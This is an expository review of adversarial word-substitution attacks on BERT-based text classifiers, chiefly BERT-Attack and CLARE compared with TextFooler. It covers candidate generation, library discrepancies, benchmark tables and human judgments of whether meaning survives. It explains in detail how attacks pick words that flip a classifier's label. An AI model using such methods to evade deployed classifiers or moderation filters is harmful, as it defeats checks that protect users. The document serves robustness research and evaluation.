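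The attack then runs the whole sentence through BERT once, with nothing masked, and stores the K most probable tokens at every position. The paper does not specify K, but TextAttack quotes correspondence in which an author says it is 48 for all datasets. A 20-token sentence therefore yields 960 candidates.

Like TextFooler and BAE, BERT-Attack goes word by word, starting with the most important. It discards candidates that are function words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms, which it finds with counter-fitted vectors. Unlike the other two, it stops at the first candidate that changes the label.

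BERT-Attack stops at the first replacement that changes the label. This saves queries, but it may miss a word further down the list that also changes the label and is closer to the original. BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech filter and does not check similarity during the search. Li and colleagues consider such checks inefficient and largely unnecessary, because BERT's predictions already depend on the context.

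BERT-Attack did use sentence-encoder similarity after generating the texts. According to the correspondence in TextAttack, it removed finished texts with low similarity, with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for sentence pairs. A threshold near zero removes almost nothing, while a higher one lowers the success rate and raises the average similarity of the remaining texts. The published averages therefore depend partly on which texts the filter removed.

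The single pass through BERT also has a drawback. Unlike BAE, BERT-Attack generates all its candidates from the original sentence. If it changes two neighbouring words, each replacement fits the old neighbour but may not fit the new one. In "heavy rain", for example, "torrential" could replace "heavy" and "traffic" could replace "rain", producing "torrential traffic".

### What the visible word contributes

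Li and colleagues use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why they leave the word unmasked. If "cat" is masked, BERT has little basis for ranking it above "dog", since "I like the dog" is just as fluent. If "cat" is visible, BERT can at least use information about the word being replaced.

It is not obvious why BERT should then predict anything except "cat". The reason lies in its training, which leaves some tokens in place and equally often inserts random ones, so BERT learns to allow for the possibility that a visible word is wrong. Let p(w) be the probability of word w given the context alone, v the visible word and V the size of the vocabulary. A model that had learned this task perfectly would assign

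$$P(v \mid v \text{ visible}) \approx \frac{p(v)}{p(v) + 1/V}, \qquad P(w \mid v \text{ visible}) = \frac{p(w)/V}{p(v) + 1/V} \quad (w \neq v)$$

If the context alone gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 and the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, "cat" receives about 99.8% once it is visible. The other words share the remaining 0.2% in proportion to p(w), so they rank in the same order as they would if "cat" were masked. If "dog" ranks above "kitten" in the masked sentence, it still does when "cat" is visible.

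So the training task does not reward BERT for ranking related words higher. They probably rank higher because of how the network computes its predictions. When "cat" is visible, the vector h that BERT computes for the position has to closely match the vector of "cat". Tokens with similar vectors, such as "cats" and "kitten", then tend to score well too. Arefyev and colleagues give much the same explanation for a related technique, in which the model gets the sentence twice, with the word masked only in the second copy.

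Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, measured how much seeing the original word helps BERT by comparing its suggestions with substitutes that people had proposed for the same words. On one benchmark, BERT's 50 most probable words included at least one human substitute in 90.3% of cases when the original word was visible, and in 79.5% when it was masked. On a larger benchmark the figures were 92.3% and 81.3%. BERT-Attack tries nearly as many candidates at each position, so it should benefit from leaving the word visible. But a list counts as a hit even if 49 of its 50 words are wrong. BERT's first suggestion matched a human substitute only 9.2% of the time with the word visible and 5.7% with it masked.

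Li and colleagues cite this work in support of leaving the word visible, but Zhou and colleagues actually advise against both extremes. They report that a visible word takes up about 99.99% of the probability, which makes the ranking of the rest unreliable. Their own method sets a random 30% of the numbers in the word's vector to zero, so that BERT receives only partial information about it. They show the difference on a sentence about a gift of wine that is "too strong to drink":

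| How BERT receives "strong" | Its suggestions |
|---|---|
| Masked | hot, thick, sweet, much |
| Fully visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much |
| Partly hidden | tough, powerful, potent, hard |

The suggestions made with the word masked fit the gap but describe different faults in the wine. Two of the suggestions made with the word visible are other forms of "strong", and both are ungrammatical after "too". A part-of-speech filter would remove "strongly", but BERT-Attack doesn't have one. Leaving the word visible can therefore reduce the grammatical fit that makes a masked language model attractive to an attacker.

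Related words are also not necessarily synonyms. In one of Arefyev and colleagues' examples, the word to replace is "phone" in a sentence about bad weather that ends "and there was no phone". All five human annotators suggested "telephone". XLNet, a language model similar to BERT, was given the original word but still ranked "electricity" and "internet" above "telephone". Either would make a fluent sentence about a different problem. In the cat example, too, the visible word may well raise the score of "dog", because the two are closely related. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that some candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

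Readers can be strict even about substitutes that other people have suggested. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) took substitutes from an earlier study whose annotators had to preserve the meaning. They asked other people whether they would use each one if they were writing the sentence. For 75.7% of the substitutes, at most half of the judges said yes. Four of the earlier annotators had suggested "kid" for "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but none of the new judges accepted it.

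### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BERT's vocabulary lacks many rarer words, so BERT breaks them into pieces and makes a separate prediction for each. BAE's authors told TextAttack's developers that BAE kept only whole words as candidates. BERT-Attack also builds new words out of pieces. It takes the K candidates for each piece, forms every combination, and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity under BERT as the candidate set.

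Suppose BERT splits "dullness" into "dull" and "ness". With 48 candidates for each piece, there are 48 × 48 = 2,304 combinations. They might include "sharpness" and "sadness", along with non-words such as "sharpment", which the perplexity ranking should place low. A three-piece word has 110,592 combinations, and a four-piece word has more than five million.

Li and colleagues tested a version of the attack that skips words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. On Yelp, this version reduced the attacked classifier's accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the full attack. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for textual entailment, accuracy fell to 14.7% with this version and 11.9% with the full attack. Replacing split words therefore makes the attack stronger, but most of its success does not depend on them.

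Handling them raised the average running time for an IMDB review only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds. The program may not have scored every combination, since OpenAttack's version uses only four candidates per piece and scores at most 24 combinations. That version also computes the combinations' perplexity without the surrounding sentence, so the ranking favours pieces that go together, whether or not the resulting word suits the text.

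TextAttack generates every combination, but a published version of its code appears to contain a mistake. The code sorts the combinations by perplexity, then keeps the first 48 in the order it generated them instead of using the sorted list. For a word of two pieces, nearly all of these 48 begin with the most probable first piece. That piece is almost always the original one, because BERT can see it.

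Someone who runs "BERT-Attack" from a library is therefore testing something different from the published attack:

| Setting | Paper and correspondence | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per position | 48 | 48, later reduced to 8 | 36 |
| Limit on words changed | 40% for most datasets | 40% | About 20% |
| Sentence-encoder filter | After the attack, threshold from 0 to 0.7 | During the search, threshold 0.2 | None |
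| Antonym filter | For sentiment tasks | None | Off by default |

TextAttack's developers cut the number of candidates to 8 because the attack was too slow, although Li and colleagues had found that their own program was almost three times as fast as TextFooler. The lack of antonym filters affects meaning more than the smaller number of candidates does, as in TextAttack's version of BAE.

### Results against TextFooler

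Li and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers using 1,000 test texts per task. Each pair of figures below gives the result for BERT-Attack first and TextFooler second. An MNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may follow from it (entailment), contradict it or do neither (neutral). The attack changes either the premise or the hypothesis, but not both.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries | USE similarity |
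|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Yelp | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| MNLI, hypothesis changed | 11 | 85.1% | 7.9% / 9.6% | 8.8% / 15.2% | 19 / 78 | 0.55 / 0.57 |
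| MNLI, premise changed | 21 | 85.1% | 11.9% / 25.3% | 7.9% / 26.5% | 44 / 152 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

In most tests, BERT-Attack leaves the classifiers slightly less accurate than TextFooler does, but the larger difference is that it changes much less text. In a Yelp review of average length, it replaces about 6 words, compared with about 20 for TextFooler. Replacing fewer words is also the main reason it needs fewer queries. Both attacks use roughly one query per word to rank the words, or 157 for such a review, and BERT-Attack then needs only about 116 more. TextFooler does better on the hypotheses of SNLI, another entailment dataset, where it reduces accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack.

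Li and colleagues take the small number of changes as a sign that BERT-Attack preserves meaning better. But an attack can also succeed with few changes because each one alters the meaning more. On Yelp, six changes by BERT-Attack moved a review almost as far from the original, as measured by USE, as twenty by TextFooler. On IMDB, the two attacks had the same average similarity although BERT-Attack changed fewer words. The comparison is imperfect because TextFooler has to satisfy its similarity and part-of-speech filters during the search, while BERT-Attack applies its similarity filter afterwards. Still, the figures do not support the idea that changing fewer words must preserve meaning better.

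The attack succeeded more often with a larger candidate set (K), while the average USE similarity fell by less than 2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the candidates "are all reasonable". That is too generous, because Chiang and Lee found high USE scores even after swapping in random common words. But after their next experiment, which discarded candidates with low BERT scores, Li and colleagues themselves suggest that some of the discarded words "may not be meaningful". Without the low-scoring candidates, the attack on IMDB needed 440 queries instead of 454 and left accuracy at 12.4% instead of 11.4%.

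The order in which BERT-Attack replaces words also matters. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, to 20.2% when it took them in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. The share of words changed was 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0%, respectively. Because even the worst order greatly reduced accuracy, the candidate replacements must account for much of the effect. Random selection did far less damage in TextFooler's test on film reviews, but that test held the share of changed words fixed, and MNLI sentences are so short that an attack in any order soon reaches an important word.

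On Yelp, the attack also reduced the accuracy of an older recurrent network from 96.0% to 1.1% and that of a larger version of BERT from 97.9% to 8.2%.

### What the human judges saw

Li and colleagues ran their human study on 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, IMDB and MNLI. Three judges rated the grammar from 1 to 5 and labeled a shuffled mix of the texts. The label accuracy below uses the majority answer, and the other scores are averages.

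| Texts | Label accuracy | Semantic score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 0.91 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB, altered | 0.85 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| MNLI, original | 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| MNLI, altered | 0.70 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The semantic score is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not print the question the judges were asked. The judges cannot simply have compared each text with its original, because the untouched IMDB reviews score 4.1 and a text compared with itself should score 5. They may have rated how much sense each text made. In that case, the small drop shows that the altered texts remained intelligible, but it is no evidence that they kept their meaning.

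The label results are clearer. With 100 texts in each group, the six-point drop on IMDB could be chance, but the twenty-point drop on MNLI is probably real. Some of the classifier's "errors" on MNLI may therefore have been correct answers to a changed question. Li and colleagues explain the drop by noting that a premise and its hypothesis share many words, and that changing one of these makes the relation harder to judge. This is plausible, but it also means that the attack often left the label too unclear for people to recognise. Their later statement that the printed examples "do not mislead human judges" should not be applied to the attack in general.

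A transfer test indirectly supports this reading. Li and colleagues gave texts altered to fool one classifier to a different one, which still labelled between 71% and 87% of the IMDB reviews correctly, but only 43% to 60% of the MNLI pairs. Edits that change the correct answer should affect most competent classifiers, whereas those that exploit a quirk of one classifier may not affect another. The higher transfer on MNLI would therefore be expected if more of the MNLI edits had changed the correct answer, although classifiers trained on the same data may also share mistakes.

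### Three examples

The paper prints three altered texts, two of them shortened reviews, and each shows one change. One reviewer complains that a television version of *Northanger Abbey* alters facts "to make the story more 'horrible?'" BERT-Attack changes "story" to "plot", and the classifier's output changes from negative to positive. Both words fit the complaint and nothing in the new sentence is favourable, so this is a real classifier error by any of the four human tests.

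The second reviewer could watch a film "over and over again" and writes, "i highly recommend it." The attack changes "highly" to "inordinately", and the classifier labels the review negative. A person would still call it positive, so the correct label is unchanged. The replacement may not preserve the meaning, though, because "inordinately" suggests that the recommendation goes too far. Replacing an intensifier doesn't always raise this doubt. In "It's very reassuring," 80% of Lee and colleagues' judges accepted "extraordinarily" in place of "very". "Inordinately recommend" is grammatical, but it is odd enough that a reader looking for signs of tampering might well notice it.

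In the third example, from MNLI, the attack changes the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies" and leaves the hypothesis as "All of the rooms have balconies off of them." The original label is contradiction, and the classifier changes its answer to neutral. Replacing "some" with "many" changes the meaning of the premise, but whether it changes the correct label depends on how one reads the sentences. In strict logic, neither premise contradicts the hypothesis, because if all the rooms have balconies, then some do, and so do many if there are enough rooms. The original label relies on the everyday suggestion that "some" means "not all". "Many" suggests this too, perhaps less strongly, and "neutral" is a defensible answer.

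### A few words in a long review

The length of the texts may explain part of the difference between the two human results. At the average rate of change, the attack replaces nine or ten words in a 215-word IMDB review and leaves more than 200 unchanged. A judge who reads that a film is worth watching over and over doesn't need the word "highly" to label the review positive. One poor replacement also has little effect on a grammar rating for the whole text, especially when the original already begins with an error, as in "i first seen this movie". In a 21-word MNLI premise, the attack changes one or two words, and the answer can depend on a single change.

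Li and colleagues did not test this interpretation. Long texts also give BERT more context, which may improve its candidates, and Li and colleagues suspect that contextual replacement works less well in very short sentences. The two tasks also differ in difficulty. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show judges each replacement beside the original word in both long and short texts, a comparison that later raters made in part. If the replacements in long reviews scored no better than those in short sentences, the high label accuracy on IMDB would be due more to the 200 words that BERT-Attack left unchanged than to its choice of replacements.

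## CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging words

BERT-Attack swaps one word for another, so the altered text is as long as the original. CLARE, short for contextualized adversarial example, can also add a word or merge two words into one. It accepts a word only if the masked language model gives it at least a minimum probability. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, ran the attack with and without this minimum, which measures fairly directly what the language model contributes. They are a different team from Li, Ma and colleagues, who wrote the BERT-Attack paper. Some of the CLARE results changed between the 2020 preprint and the 2021 conference paper.

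### Three kinds of edit

CLARE uses a small version of RoBERTa, a masked language model closely related to BERT, and places the mask in three ways. The last column of the table shows some of the model's suggestions for a news story about "the government's cybersecurity chief".

| Edit | Where the mask goes | Simple example | Suggestions in the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Over one word | "The movie is fantastic" becomes "The movie is amazing" | For "cybersecurity": security, surveillance, cryptography |
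| Insert | Between two words | "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend" | After "cybersecurity": technology, defense, intelligence |
| Merge | Over two neighbouring words at once | "New York" becomes "York" | For "cybersecurity chief": chief, consultant, scientist |

A merge that returns one of the two original words, such as "chief", deletes the other, while a merge that returns "scientist" changes the job of the man in the story. TextFooler can't attack "cybersecurity" because the word is missing from its vocabulary, but a masked language model can, because it predicts a replacement from only the words around the gap.

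Enough replacements, insertions and merges could turn any text into any other, so CLARE relies on its thresholds and a limit on the number of edits to keep the result close to the original.

### How CLARE chooses and orders its edits

For each mask, CLARE draws up a candidate set. If x is the original text, x̃ the text with the mask in it, and x̃<sub>z</sub> the text with the word z in the gap, the set is

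$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z \in \mathcal{V} \;:\; p_{MLM}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k, \;\; \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\}$$

Here V is RoBERTa's vocabulary. A candidate must have a probability above k in the gap, and the resulting text must have a sentence-encoder similarity to the original above ℓ. Raising k makes the output more fluent, and raising ℓ makes it more similar to the original, but either change causes more attacks to fail.

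The definition includes no part-of-speech or antonym filter, so little prevents "bad" from replacing "good". The similarity check covers only a 15-word window around the edit. TextAttack's version of CLARE sets ℓ at 0.7 and skips the check for texts shorter than the window. It requires RoBERTa to assign a replacement word a probability of at least 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The minimum is 0.005 for merges and zero for insertions, so an inserted word only has to be among the 50 most probable.

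CLARE then picks the candidate that leaves the victim classifier f with the least confidence in the correct label y:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \; p_f(y \mid \tilde{x}_z)$$

When several candidates flip the label, TextFooler and BAE choose the one most similar to the original, while CLARE always chooses the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. This may lead CLARE to choose words that are real evidence for the wrong label, such as a business term in a technology story.

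CLARE scores each edit a as −p<sub>f</sub>(y | a(x)), the negative of the classifier's confidence in the correct label after the edit. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and at "cybersecurity" the best replacement lowers this to 0.70, the best insertion to 0.60 and the best merge to 0.75. CLARE keeps the insertion, with a score of −0.60, and drops the other two, because it allows only one edit per position. It does the same at every position, applies the edit with the highest score, and queries the classifier. If the label hasn't changed, CLARE adds the next-best edit, and continues until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

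TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack first decide which words matter, then look for replacements. CLARE instead ranks finished edits, so it can find a spot where deleting the original word would have little effect but adding a new one would have a large effect. The drawback is that it has to try many candidates. With up to 50 candidates for each of three edits, a 46-word story could require nearly 7,000 queries before CLARE applies any edit, though the thresholds remove many candidates first. On the same graphics card, Li and colleagues measured about nine seconds per text for CLARE and under three for TextFooler.

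Like BERT-Attack, CLARE computes all its edits from the original text, so neighbouring edits may not fit together. The published algorithm doesn't check similarity again after combining the edits, so the final text could be less similar to the original than any single edit would suggest.

### Results on news stories

The main comparison uses AG News, whose stories fall into four categories: world, sport, business, and science and technology. Each attack targeted a BERT classifier on 1,000 test stories of at most 100 words. The original stories had an average perplexity of 62.8. LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, counted the grammar errors each attack added per story.

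| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a GPT-2 filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

CLARE had the best average on every measure. It had a much higher success rate than BERT-Attack but added only one fewer grammatical error in every 12 or 13 stories. TextFooler added more than eight times as many errors per story as CLARE, but it also changed nearly four times as many words, so much of CLARE's grammatical advantage over TextFooler comes from needing fewer edits. Per changed word, TextFooler added a little over twice as many errors as CLARE, and BERT-Attack added only slightly more.

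The success rates are much lower than in the BERT-Attack paper, where TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier on about 87% of the AG News stories that the classifier had labelled correctly, and BERT-Attack did so on about 89%. Li and colleagues say on their code page that they trained their classifiers to be more robust than those used in the TextFooler paper. They also gave every attack the same similarity filter during the search, which the original BERT-Attack doesn't have. Their success rates can be compared with each other because every attack followed the same rules, but not with rates from other papers.

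The CLARE paper leaves BAE out on the grounds that BAE performs similarly to BERT-Attack. The paper also describes BAE as inserting words only next to a replaced word, which is true of the BAE-R+I mode but not of BAE-I.

### Removing the language model

To find out what the masked language model contributes, Li and colleagues removed the minimum probability k. Trying the whole vocabulary would have taken too long, so the attack drew 200 random tokens for each gap, discarded those that failed the similarity check, and chose the most damaging of the rest. In the published version of the paper, this changed the AG News results as follows:

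| | Success rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the minimum probability | 79.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Without it | 95.7% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

CLARE succeeds more often without its language model, fooling the classifier on nearly every story with random words that pass the similarity filter. The model's main role is therefore to rule out words that would fool the classifier but don't fit. Using it lowers the success rate by about 17 percentage points, but the attack adds only a quarter as many grammar errors as it does without the model.

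The similarity figures are more surprising. The USE filter was still on when average similarity fell to 0.61, so the filter alone doesn't keep the whole text close to the original. An earlier version of the paper, in which the full attack succeeded on only 65.3% of stories, has a more detailed set of tests:

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | USE similarity |
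|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 65.3% | 5.9% | 82.3 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Replacements only | 58.8% | 7.9% | 85.6 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Insertions only | 59.4% | 6.9% | 94.8 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Merges only | 21.0% | 6.2% | 95.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| No minimum similarity | 70.0% | 5.4% | 80.9 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| No minimum probability | 89.5% | 5.1% | 194.1 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Removing the minimum similarity lowered average similarity by 0.04, while removing the language model's minimum probability lowered it by 0.12. The minimum probability therefore did more to keep the USE score high than the filter that uses USE directly, probably because words that fit a gap in a baseball report are more likely than random words to be about baseball.

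Insertion and replacement worked about equally well on their own. Combining all three edits raised the success rate by only about six percentage points over insertion alone. Merging did poorly by itself, partly because Li and colleagues restricted it to noun phrases, but it added almost no grammar errors.

Even the version of CLARE that chose random words instead of using the language model had a lower perplexity and fewer added errors than TextFooler, which draws its candidates from lists of near-synonyms. The random version added fewer errors because it changed only 5.1% of the words, compared with 23.3% for TextFooler. Per changed word, it added about three times as many.

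Li and colleagues also tried other models for filling the gaps. The attack succeeded on 65.3% of stories with the small version of RoBERTa, 64.9% with the full-sized version and 63.9% with BERT. They suggest that BERT does worse because the victim is also a BERT model, much as Garg and Ramakrishnan explained BAE-R's weakness against BERT. But a difference of 1.4 points on 1,000 stories could easily be chance, so it hardly supports the explanation. BERT did add more grammar errors, 0.96 per story, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.25 that BERT-Attack added using the same kind of model.

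No one judged the texts from these tests by eye, so it remains open whether the minimum probability also helps to preserve meaning.

### Scoring one language model's choices with another

Perplexity is weaker evidence for the language model's contribution than the grammar count. CLARE accepts only words that are probable under RoBERTa, and Li and colleagues then measure fluency with GPT-2, a left-to-right model. This test is partly circular. Although the models differ, both learned from large amounts of text which words usually occur together, so a word that is probable under RoBERTa will often be probable under GPT-2 as well. Part of CLARE's good perplexity therefore comes from how it selects words, regardless of what a reader would think of them.

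To make a stronger baseline, Li and colleagues added a filter to TextFooler that keeps only the 20% of candidates that small GPT-2 rates as most fluent. They then measured perplexity with the same model. On Yelp reviews, the filter reduced TextFooler's perplexity from 163.3 to 90.0, but the number of added grammar errors fell only from 1.23 to 1.21. BERT-Attack had almost the same perplexity, 90.8, but added only 0.27 errors.

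Li and colleagues take the similar perplexities as a sign that choosing words in context does not guarantee better fluency. The grammar counts suggest instead that the filter improved perplexity much more than grammar, because it selected words using the same model that was later used to measure perplexity.

*GLARE* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2022), another attack, used a version of GPT-2 trained to fill gaps, which can write several words at a time, and measured perplexity with the standard small GPT-2. On Yelp, it changed 56.7% of the words, yet the altered reviews had a lower perplexity than the originals (48.2 against 53.4). Such heavy changes are unlikely to have improved the English, so lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better writing. Some other rows in the same table seem to repeat TextFooler's results by mistake, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

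The problem also affects research on machine translation and summarization. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that scoring a text without comparing it with a version written by a person amounts to judging one text-generating model by another. They also argue that such scores favour models similar to the one doing the scoring.

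One of the scores they tested is the average log-probability of a translation under a translation model, and they searched for outputs that maximised it. One German sentence described a man with a hangover, using a word that also means "cat". The search produced "he has only one powerful cat", which got a better score (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6).

CLARE is a milder case, because people wrote most of the text that GPT-2 scores. The attack changes only about three words in a 46-word story. But the mistranslation is still a relevant error, because the sentence is fluent but about the wrong thing.

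LanguageTool avoids this circularity because it applies grammar rules rather than measuring how probable a word is. Its count of grammatical errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71 when Li and colleagues removed the minimum probability. This is better evidence that the language model keeps out ungrammatical words than the rise in perplexity is. The similarity score has the same weakness as perplexity, because every attack in the comparison selects words with USE, and Li and colleagues also score the results with USE. They acknowledge that they rely mostly on their human study to assess similarity.

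### What the judges preferred

For the human study, Li and colleagues sampled 300 AG News stories on which both CLARE and TextFooler had fooled the classifier. Crowd workers read the original story and the two altered versions, then chose which version was closer in meaning to the original and which was more fluent and grammatical. They could also rate the two as equal. Each question received five responses per story.

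| Question | Prefer CLARE | Equal | Prefer TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer in meaning to the original? | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% |
| Which is more fluent and grammatical? | 42.5% | 48.6% | 8.9% |

These are clear wins for CLARE. Having each judge compare two versions of the same story is also a good design, because how strict the judge is in general doesn't matter. Of the two attacks, CLARE is the better choice for someone who cares about meaning or grammar.

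The result only compares CLARE with TextFooler, so it doesn't measure how good CLARE's texts are. If TextFooler's version of a story is gibberish and CLARE's reports a different event in good English, a judge could reasonably prefer CLARE's on both questions. The middle option on the form was "Both equally well/badly", so the 28.1% who chose it for meaning may have thought that both versions were faithful or that neither was. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people rated meaning preservation on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average over all the attacks was only 2.11.

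The judges also compared whole stories rather than individual edits. In a 46-word story, TextFooler changes about eleven words and CLARE about three, so CLARE could be rated closer in meaning even if each of its edits were worse. This is more likely because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words. A comparison with BERT-Attack would have been more informative, because BERT-Attack changes nearly as few words as CLARE, but Li and colleagues used only TextFooler in the human study.

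The selection of stories may matter too. Based on the published success rates, TextFooler failed on at least 29% of the stories on which CLARE succeeded, and the study left these out. They may have needed more edits or more drastic ones.

The judges were told to ignore differences in numbers and in the names of people, places and organisations, which make up many of the facts in a news story. Both attacks change names, so this rule doesn't necessarily favour CLARE, but it makes "closer in meaning" narrower than a newspaper reader would understand it to be.

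The workers also assigned each altered story to a category. They agreed with the dataset's label for 68.0% of CLARE's stories and 70.1% of TextFooler's. The confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't evidence that TextFooler preserves labels better, but CLARE lacks the large lead it had on the other two questions. Agreement was only 71% even for the original stories. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlapping categories, since a story about a technology company can belong under business or under science and technology.

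TextFooler does almost perfectly on this test, but people's agreement on a story's label is very weak evidence that the facts have survived. People can identify the topic even after an attack has mangled a quarter of the words. TextFooler's version of one baseball report reads "for his career high 10th victoria" and "Thursday blackness", and it is still obviously about baseball.

### Fluent changes of fact

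On AG News, 64% of the words CLARE replaced were nouns, and about 48% of its insertions were in noun phrases. In a news story, noun phrases often identify who was involved and what they were dealing with.

In one of the paper's examples, the phone company Sprint is in talks "about using a network the chipmaker is building to deliver live television" to its customers. CLARE merges "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm" and replaces "live" with "cable". The first edit preserves almost all of the meaning, because Qualcomm is the chipmaker in the story. The second changes the product, because viewers see live television as it is broadcast, while cable television is a way of delivering channels.

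TextFooler's version contains the phrase "consolidation to doing viva television", and no reader would rely on that sentence. In this case, CLARE's better grammar makes its factual error harder to notice, because a reader has no reason to doubt that the story is about cable. The classifier's answer changes from science and technology to business, which is a reasonable label for either version because both describe talks between two companies.

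Sometimes the edit justifies the classifier's new answer. DBpedia, a dataset of short encyclopedia entries, includes one about a clothing shop called Yellow Rat Bastard. CLARE inserts "Mall" after the name, and the classifier changes its answer from company to building. In a positive Yelp review, the customer says the server was new, "but that did not impact our service at all". CLARE replaces "impact" with "enhance", so the remark no longer excuses the server and sounds more like a complaint.

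In an example from MNLI, CLARE does the same with an insertion. The premise is "She began snapping her fingers and saying the word eagerly, but nothing happened," and the hypothesis is "She became frustrated when the spell didn't work." The correct label is neutral, because nothing in the premise shows how she felt. CLARE inserts "unexpected", so that the premise ends "but nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier labels the pair a contradiction.

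The altered premise rules out only surprising results, while the original rules out any result. If the woman expected the spell to work, "nothing unexpected happened" suggests that it did, which contradicts the hypothesis. If she expected it to fail, the label should still be neutral. The word "eagerly" somewhat favors the first reading, so the classifier's answer is defensible.

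## Whether each changed word keeps the meaning: two studies with human raters

The judges in CLARE's human study compared whole news stories in which most words were unchanged. Two other studies focused raters on the changed words. Morris and colleagues highlighted every difference between the original and the altered text. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked raters about one replacement at a time. On average, raters in both studies did not agree that the meaning was preserved. Those in the second study gave the lowest ratings to BERT-Attack and BAE, the two attacks that choose words to fit the sentence.

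### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, has a ready-made form called "Semantic Similarity", on which people rate how similar two sentences are, from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues warn that this wording favours word-replacement attacks, whose outputs share most of their words with the originals.

Morris and colleagues instead showed raters the original and altered passages side by side, highlighted the characters that differed, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. For each combination of attack method and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each text, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). A text counted as preserving meaning if its average rating was at least 4 ("Agree").

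TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Raters were objecting to changes like one TextFooler made to a film review, where it replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The genetic attack also gives some idea of how much the question's wording matters. Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers how similar the attack's reviews were to the originals, and the average answer fell slightly on the "similar" side of the scale. The average fell on the "disagree" side when Morris and colleagues asked about meaning. The raters and texts also differed, so the wording may not be the only cause, and neither team reports trying both questions on the same texts.

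Raters also disagreed a good deal. On a typical text, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common of the five answers. An average near 3 can therefore hide a split between raters who thought the text had kept its meaning and raters who thought it hadn't.

A text could pass as genuine even if its replacement words changed the meaning. In a separate test on one-sentence film reviews, raters thought that a computer had altered 57% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the untouched ones. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reprints some of the individual votes, including those on a review in which "payne has created a beautiful canvas" had become "payne has fabricated a sumptuous canvas". Four of the ten raters thought the altered version was genuine.

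### Tightening the filters until raters agree

Morris and colleagues then looked for filter settings at which people would agree that the meaning was the same. They first showed raters pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between counter-fitted word vectors at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts from each. On average, raters agreed that the texts kept their meaning at 0.98. This threshold does not carry over directly to USE, because they measured sentence similarity with a version of BERT trained for that task. They also added the grammar checker LanguageTool to the search.

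| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, tightened | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

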